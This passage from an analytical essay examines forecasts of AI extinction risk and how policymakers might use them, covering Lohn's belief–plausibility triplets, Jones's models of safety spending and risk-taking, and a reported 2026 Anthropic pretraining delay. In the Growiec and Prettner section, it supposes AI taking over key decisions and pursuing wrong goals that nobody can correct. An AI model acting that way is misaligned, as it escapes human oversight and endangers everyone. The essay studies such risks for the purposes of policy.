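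Harford is right that a single probability, such as Hubinger's, doesn't show which precautions would work. A detailed scenario can show a government what to prepare for, but how much the government should spend still depends on how likely the scenario is.

### Should policymakers ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience policies over restrictions on AI, made the fullest case against using these forecasts in policy. Governments need to justify costly measures to people who disagree with them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction by AI. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as research.

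Insurers use a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Their estimates might change by 20% if they chose a different set. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

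A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often larger ones should happen and how much damage they would do. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop, so they must rely on their own judgement. The tournament's participants mostly gave the kinds of reasons that anyone might give in a conversation about superintelligence.

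Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on ordinary questions, which might lead people to trust a forecaster's judgement, could hide a habit of greatly overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

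Suppose we grade them with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For an event with a true probability p below 1%, F's expected advantage over G is

p · ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/0.99).

F's advantage averages about 0.0025 for events in that range. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so the average over all events is about 0.000025. Luck affects the scores much more. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the scores have a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). This falls to the size of F's advantage only after about 160 million forecasts, which matches their figure of roughly a hundred million. They put the number at about a trillion for the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

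But these numbers are so large only because F and G predict different events. If both predict the same events, most of the luck cancels, and F needs between 100,000 and 200,000 forecasts to come out ahead 95% of the time. If we compare them only on events that F puts below 1%, one or two thousand are enough. That is still a lot, and it would take ten times as many if G's minimum were 0.1%, but somebody could run such a test.

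We also learn little from the example about someone who says 10%. If that person gave 10% to a hundred events whose true probability was 1%, we would expect about one to happen instead of ten, and the error would soon be obvious. We can't run this test for AI catastrophe because there aren't a hundred similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends mostly on the lack of a reference class, and the difficulty of scoring rare events adds less support than their figures suggest.

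### Are the forecasts too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters overestimate the risk of AI catastrophe. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The log score may also push estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Under this rule, an unsure forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible, although Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a belief.

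For a decision, however, the mean is the right number. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely gets the best expected log score by reporting 5.05%, which is also the probability to use when calculating the safeguard's expected utility. The scoring rule therefore doesn't inflate the estimate in this case.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year, but it had done so by the end of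 November.

This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The panel considers catastrophe more likely if AI progress is rapid. If its members underestimate the chance of rapid progress, their overall estimate of 5% by 2100 will be too low, even if their estimates of the risk under slow and rapid progress are both right.

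### Deciding without a forecast

A government that considers the forecasts worthless still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. Discarding the forecasts leaves it with whatever it believed before it saw them, but doesn't show that this earlier belief should have been below the 2% at which the safeguard breaks even.

A reader raised a similar objection in a comment on the essay, asking whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but this too is a judgement about probabilities that nobody can measure. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. They also say that a p(doom) of 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies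 a figure of around 0.015%. At that probability, the safeguard would be worth less than a tenth of a unit.

They could reply that the burden of proof belongs to whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. They use this principle to explain why they examine reasons for overestimating the risk but not reasons for underestimating it. The principle is reasonable for a ban on publishing AI models, which takes a freedom away from people who may not share the government's fears. It gives much less support to refusing to spend public money on safety research, since governments often make spending decisions based on uncertain forecasts.

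Another reader raised a problem that affects both high and low estimates. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect them. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. Someone who puts the risk at 0.4% may be assuming that governments will take strong precautions, in which case it would be a mistake to use that figure to argue against them. Forecasters should therefore say what precautions their estimates assume, and ideally give a second estimate without them.

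### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, wants experts to show how much evidence they have as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he proposes replacing a single probability with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N) and ignorance (I). He calls C the Belief in a catastrophe. Its Plausibility is 1 − N, or everything the evidence has not ruled out.

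The method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes a lack of evidence for a claim from evidence against it. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives 80% Belief that Mustard is guilty. The other 20% isn't evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

For CSET's die, with one starred side, two blank and three unseen, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest chances given earlier, 1/6 and 4/6. To get a single probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates

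p = C / (C + N),

which is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides people have seen.

He then shows that very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. The table includes several of his triplets for the 2023 groups' starting estimates of 0.25 and 0.001. The last column uses another method, which divides the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | Ignorance split evenly |
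|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 | 0.4995 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | 0.2505 |

If the last two rows described the concerned group and the sceptics, both groups would see the same small amount of evidence for a catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it. Lohn doesn't claim that they thought this, since nobody asked them for triplets. He argues that asking for them could show whether people disagree about the case for catastrophe, the case against it, or how much they know.

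The second row also shows how much the method of converting to a probability matters. An expert who is almost completely ignorant gets a figure of 25%, because the formula depends only on the ratio of C to N, and here there is three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it. The figure would still be 25% with a thousandth of the evidence. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives 49.9%. This avoids relying on very little evidence, but it assumes that catastrophe and no catastrophe are equally likely wherever evidence is missing. That assumption raises the sceptics' figure from 0.1% to 25%, which few of them would accept.

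A decision-maker with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] could therefore value the safeguard at 0.5 units using Belief, 125 using Lohn's probability, 249.5 using an even split, or 498.5 using Plausibility. Lohn doesn't say which to use, and notes that high Plausibility might lead to more aggressive policy without giving a rule for when it should. The decision-maker could treat Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range and apply maxmin or another rule for sets of probabilities, but Lohn warns that the two are not always valid bounds once experts conflict.

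### Combining two experts

Lohn uses two imaginary experts to explain how to combine triplets. One is 15% confident of catastrophe and the other 20%. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's confidence in catastrophe by the other's confidence in no catastrophe and adding the results.

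Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.29, or 0.71. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance. Lohn also works out what happens if each expert is only 30% reliable, and if the experts have no evidence against catastrophe at all:

| What the experts know | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everything they need | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
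| 30% reliable | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |
| No evidence against catastrophe | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |

The same stated figures of 15% and 20% can thus give a combined Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending mainly on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%. An analyst who doesn't ask the experts about the remainder has to guess how to treat it.

The 4.2% in the first row is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the two figures as independent evidence and in effect starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe. Both 15% and 20% therefore count as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from 10% and separately found evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, combining that evidence would give about 28%. The method depends on a prior, even though it seems to avoid one.

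A single confident expert can also decide the result. Suppose one expert is certain there will be no catastrophe, while another is 99% sure there will be one and assigns the remaining 1% to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule gives a Belief in catastrophe of zero, the same as if the second expert were left out. Yager's rule gives [0, 0.01, 0.99], which preserves the disagreement but gives a policymaker almost no information.

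Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is seldom true of people who have read the same papers about AI. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric average of their entries and rescales the results to add up to one. With the triplets for 30% reliability, this gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which his formula converts to about 17%. He accepts that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of their evidence than at judging probabilities.

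He says policymakers should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but should also ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it. Someone who maximises expected utility, has settled on a probability and must decide now would not need to know the strength of the evidence. But knowing it could help a government decide whether to pay for research first. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] has little left to learn, while one at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] might completely change a 25% estimate after one good study.

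## How much to pay, or to slow AI, when the risk is unknown

The right amount to spend on preventing a catastrophe depends on how far the money lowers its probability, as well as on the probability itself. Jones combines the two in a simple model. People have income y, consume c and spend x on reducing the risk of extinction, δ(x), which they face once, at the end of a period of about ten years. They choose x to maximise

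u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y.

V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = ε · δ(x) · βV / (u′(c) · c),

where ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of remaining life relative to current consumption.

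For a baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Jones also values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2% and the other inputs, including how well spending works, varied widely. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the simulations. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

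These shares seem too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending against ten years of income. Correcting this divides the value of life by ten, so 15.8% becomes the right share for a 10% risk. For a 1% risk the best share is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk reaches about 2.4%. The best share would also be zero in more than three-quarters of the main set of simulations.

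Someone who thinks a 0.1% risk and a 10% risk are equally likely should still spend a lot. At the mean risk of 5.05%, the corrected model gives 8.4% of GDP a year. Averaging the best spending shares for each risk, which are zero for the lower and 15.8% for the higher, gives 7.9%. Jones's simulations use this second method, which suits people who will learn the model's inputs before they spend. A government that has to choose before it learns them needs the single share with the best average result across the possible inputs.

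Nobody has measured how well spending to reduce AI risk works, and its effectiveness matters even more than the size of the risk. Kosonen assumes that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If the whole world pays, that makes the first billion roughly 3,000 times as effective as in Jones's baseline, and large safety programmes would be worth funding even if the risk were far below 0.1%. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations. For AI, that conclusion is well supported if the first projects are anywhere near as effective as Kosonen assumes, but not if they are as ineffective as Jones assumes.

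### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Slowing AI has a different kind of cost, because it postpones whatever good AI would do. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published as an article in 2024, supposes that AI raises economic growth to a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. People should keep using it until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

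Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer.

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, people should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on η, which in Weitzman's model sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is 1, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. But if δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, so they should never start. If η is 1 and they think δ is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, they should use AI for about seven and a half years.

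In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk they should accept:

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With an η of 2, even unlimited consumption adds little to welfare, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. Longer lives add much more, since they directly offset the risk of death. A mean risk of 5.05% is slightly too high if AI only brings 10% growth, but easily acceptable if AI also halves mortality. So the case for slowing AI depends heavily on what AI would do for medicine, which is about as uncertain as the risk.

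Giving more weight to the future can strengthen the case for or against accepting AI's risk. With unlimited consumption and an η of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. Jones also points out that AI seems most dangerous in the circumstances where it would be most useful. Someone who takes the benefits from an optimistic forecast should not take the risk from a forecast in which AI achieves very little.

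Jones suggests that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer. Houlden's extension of the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* adds the option of pausing deployment for safety work and allows for economic growth from other sources, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

### Catastrophes that come later

An AI system might also behave well for decades before causing a disaster. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, allow for this with four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which start out right go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). Then

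p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. Halving the chance that the goals are wrong from the start lowers it only to 16%, because some systems that start with the right goals still fail later.

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways AI could go wrong. It might not care about people at all, or might pursue a version of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water. It might include something deadly in its idea of what people want, or ignore the increasing side effects of rapid growth. It might also stop working after everyone has come to depend on it. A later disaster counts for less if people discount future welfare. At 2% a year, welfare a century from now has only 14% of its present weight, so rapid growth in the meantime can outweigh extinction at the end, which it never can without discounting.

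They find that with an η above 1, a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk, and might give up the technology if some risk remained. With an η of 1 or less, the planner might keep the technology despite that risk, but would still pay a lot for safety. They warn that the people who actually decide, such as company heads and political leaders, may be much less cautious than the public. In Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

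Their planner faces a hard choice partly because they assume that very rapid growth requires people to hand over control permanently, since human decisions would slow the economy down. In their comparison case, growth is only 1.75% a year. If AI could bring much of the growth and medical progress while people stayed in charge, the planner would have a better option than either.

### Protection against several catastrophes

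In 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that governments can go wrong by judging protections against different catastrophes one at a time. Suppose η is 2, and people would give up 50% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe and 20% to avert another. Averting the first costs 40% and the second 15%, so each seems worth its price. In their model, the values combine as

1/(1 − w) = 1 + w₁/(1 − w₁) + w₂/(1 − w₂),

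where w₁ and w₂ are the shares people would pay to avert each catastrophe alone, and w is the share they would pay to avert both. This makes w 56%, not 70%. Once people have averted the first catastrophe, they would pay only 11% to avert the second, which is less than it costs.

This happens because the catastrophes make survivors poorer, and another loss hurts poor people more. Extinction can have the opposite effect because people who are safe from other threats have more future to lose to AI, as Thorstad's example of a dangerous world showed. The interaction hardly matters for small programmes, but a government considering several projects that each cost a tenth of its economy should assess them together.

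### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. More than 100 technical staff also moved to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

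The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the same group's model. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The table shows how long each wait would postpone three milestones:

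| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all office work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

These figures assume that developers apply the wait to every new AI model. The two sets of results also come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other.

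Two or three days is an estimate of time and does not measure safety. Six weeks of work on security might prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but no one has published an estimate of how much risk that would remove. The postponement also does the public very little harm, since it delays any benefits by only a few days.

### What a longer pause would have to achieve

Suppose a pause postpones dangerous AI by m months. Leaving aside what people learn in the meantime, it is worthwhile if

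m · r > m · b + q · h,

where r is the extinction risk it removes per month and b is the cost of a month's lost benefits, expressed as an equivalent amount of extinction risk. The last term is the chance q that a less careful rival takes the lead because of the pause, multiplied by the extra risk h if that happens. All the risks are in percentage points.

Jones's growth model gives a rough figure for b. With an η of 2, growth of 10% and a mean risk of 5.05%, losing a year of AI's benefits is as bad as about 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, or 0.55 if AI would also halve mortality. In the second case, a year's pause is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from 5.05% to below 4.5%. Removing 1% of the remaining risk each month would be just enough. If the risk were known to be 0.1%, a year's pause would lose more than it gained, even if it removed all of the risk.

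Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement that would halt the development of more dangerous AI while leaving people free to use current systems. Under such a pause, people would lose only the benefits that require more advanced AI.

A pause also prolongs exposure to other dangers that AI might reduce. If pandemics and wars carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and advanced AI would halve that risk, each year of delay adds 0.05 percentage points to the total risk of extinction. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which faster growth can lower total risk, because richer societies can afford more protection and so get through a dangerous period sooner.

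The hardest figure to estimate is r. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei also thinks the right choices by developers and governments can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, and Lifland's group has proposed delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the risk stays high until researchers solve some central problem, a short pause may remove almost none of it, while a long one removes most. Multiplying one month's benefit by the number of months would then be misleading.

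In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares developing frontier AI to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is fair if slowing down doesn't help clear the fog. Lower speed helps only if it gives the driver time to see the edge, so anyone arguing for a pause should explain what researchers would do with the time.

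### If rivals keep going

According to Amodei's announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the post, imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does.

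If a pause has a 10% chance of giving a competitor the lead, the company loses 2 percentage points. To make up for this, the extra safety work would have to raise the company's own 80% to more than 82.2%. If the chance of losing the lead is 25%, the work would have to raise it to almost 87%. A six-week delay probably doesn't often change the order of the leaders, but a year's pause by one company easily could.

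If every company believes that it is the careful one, none will pause for long by itself, even if they would all be safer pausing together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI deliberately. An agreement that countries could verify would reduce q, and might justify a pause that would be too risky for one company alone.

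Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing the lead. This limits the loss if negotiations fail, although a rival could gain several months in the meantime. Someone averse to ambiguity has no simple answer, because the effects of slowing AI may be as unclear as the danger, as with climate policy.

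### Learning before an irreversible step

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly society should adopt a technology that could bring large benefits but also do irreversible damage. Because society learns about the danger over time, it should adopt the technology gradually. Faster progress can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage grows with the technology's power.

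A version of the safeguard example shows why. Suppose that deploying an AI system brings 60 units of benefit, while the catastrophe would still do 1,000 units of harm and has a probability of either 0.1% or 10%, with both equally likely. Deploying now is worth 60 − 50.5 = 9.5 units. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 57 units but might reveal the true risk. If it does, the developer deploys only if the risk is low, which is worth 28 units on average. If it doesn't, deploying after the wait is worth 6.5 units. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of learning the true risk is above 14%.

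As with the safeguard, waiting has value only because the true probability is uncertain, but here the uncertainty is a reason to delay AI rather than the safeguard. Waiting also helps only if people learn something useful in time, and the forecasters who argued about AI in 2023 expected even one of the best tests to leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

Researchers may learn more from a waiting period after training than from a delay before it, because they can test the new model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that ties the length of a pause to what people learn. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring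 AI. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but think other ways of slowing AI would work better, partly because developers could game the measure.

The time available for learning may be short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, a few months would be a large part of the time left to study less powerful systems.

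Anthropic can end its delay at any time, but it can't take back a stolen model, and nobody can undo an extinction. That is a good reason to try short delays even when their benefits are unclear. The effects of long pauses are harder to reverse, because people may die waiting for a treatment, and a company that falls behind a reckless competitor may never catch up. A government could limit these losses by approving a pause for a few months at a time and deciding in advance what evidence would end or extend it.
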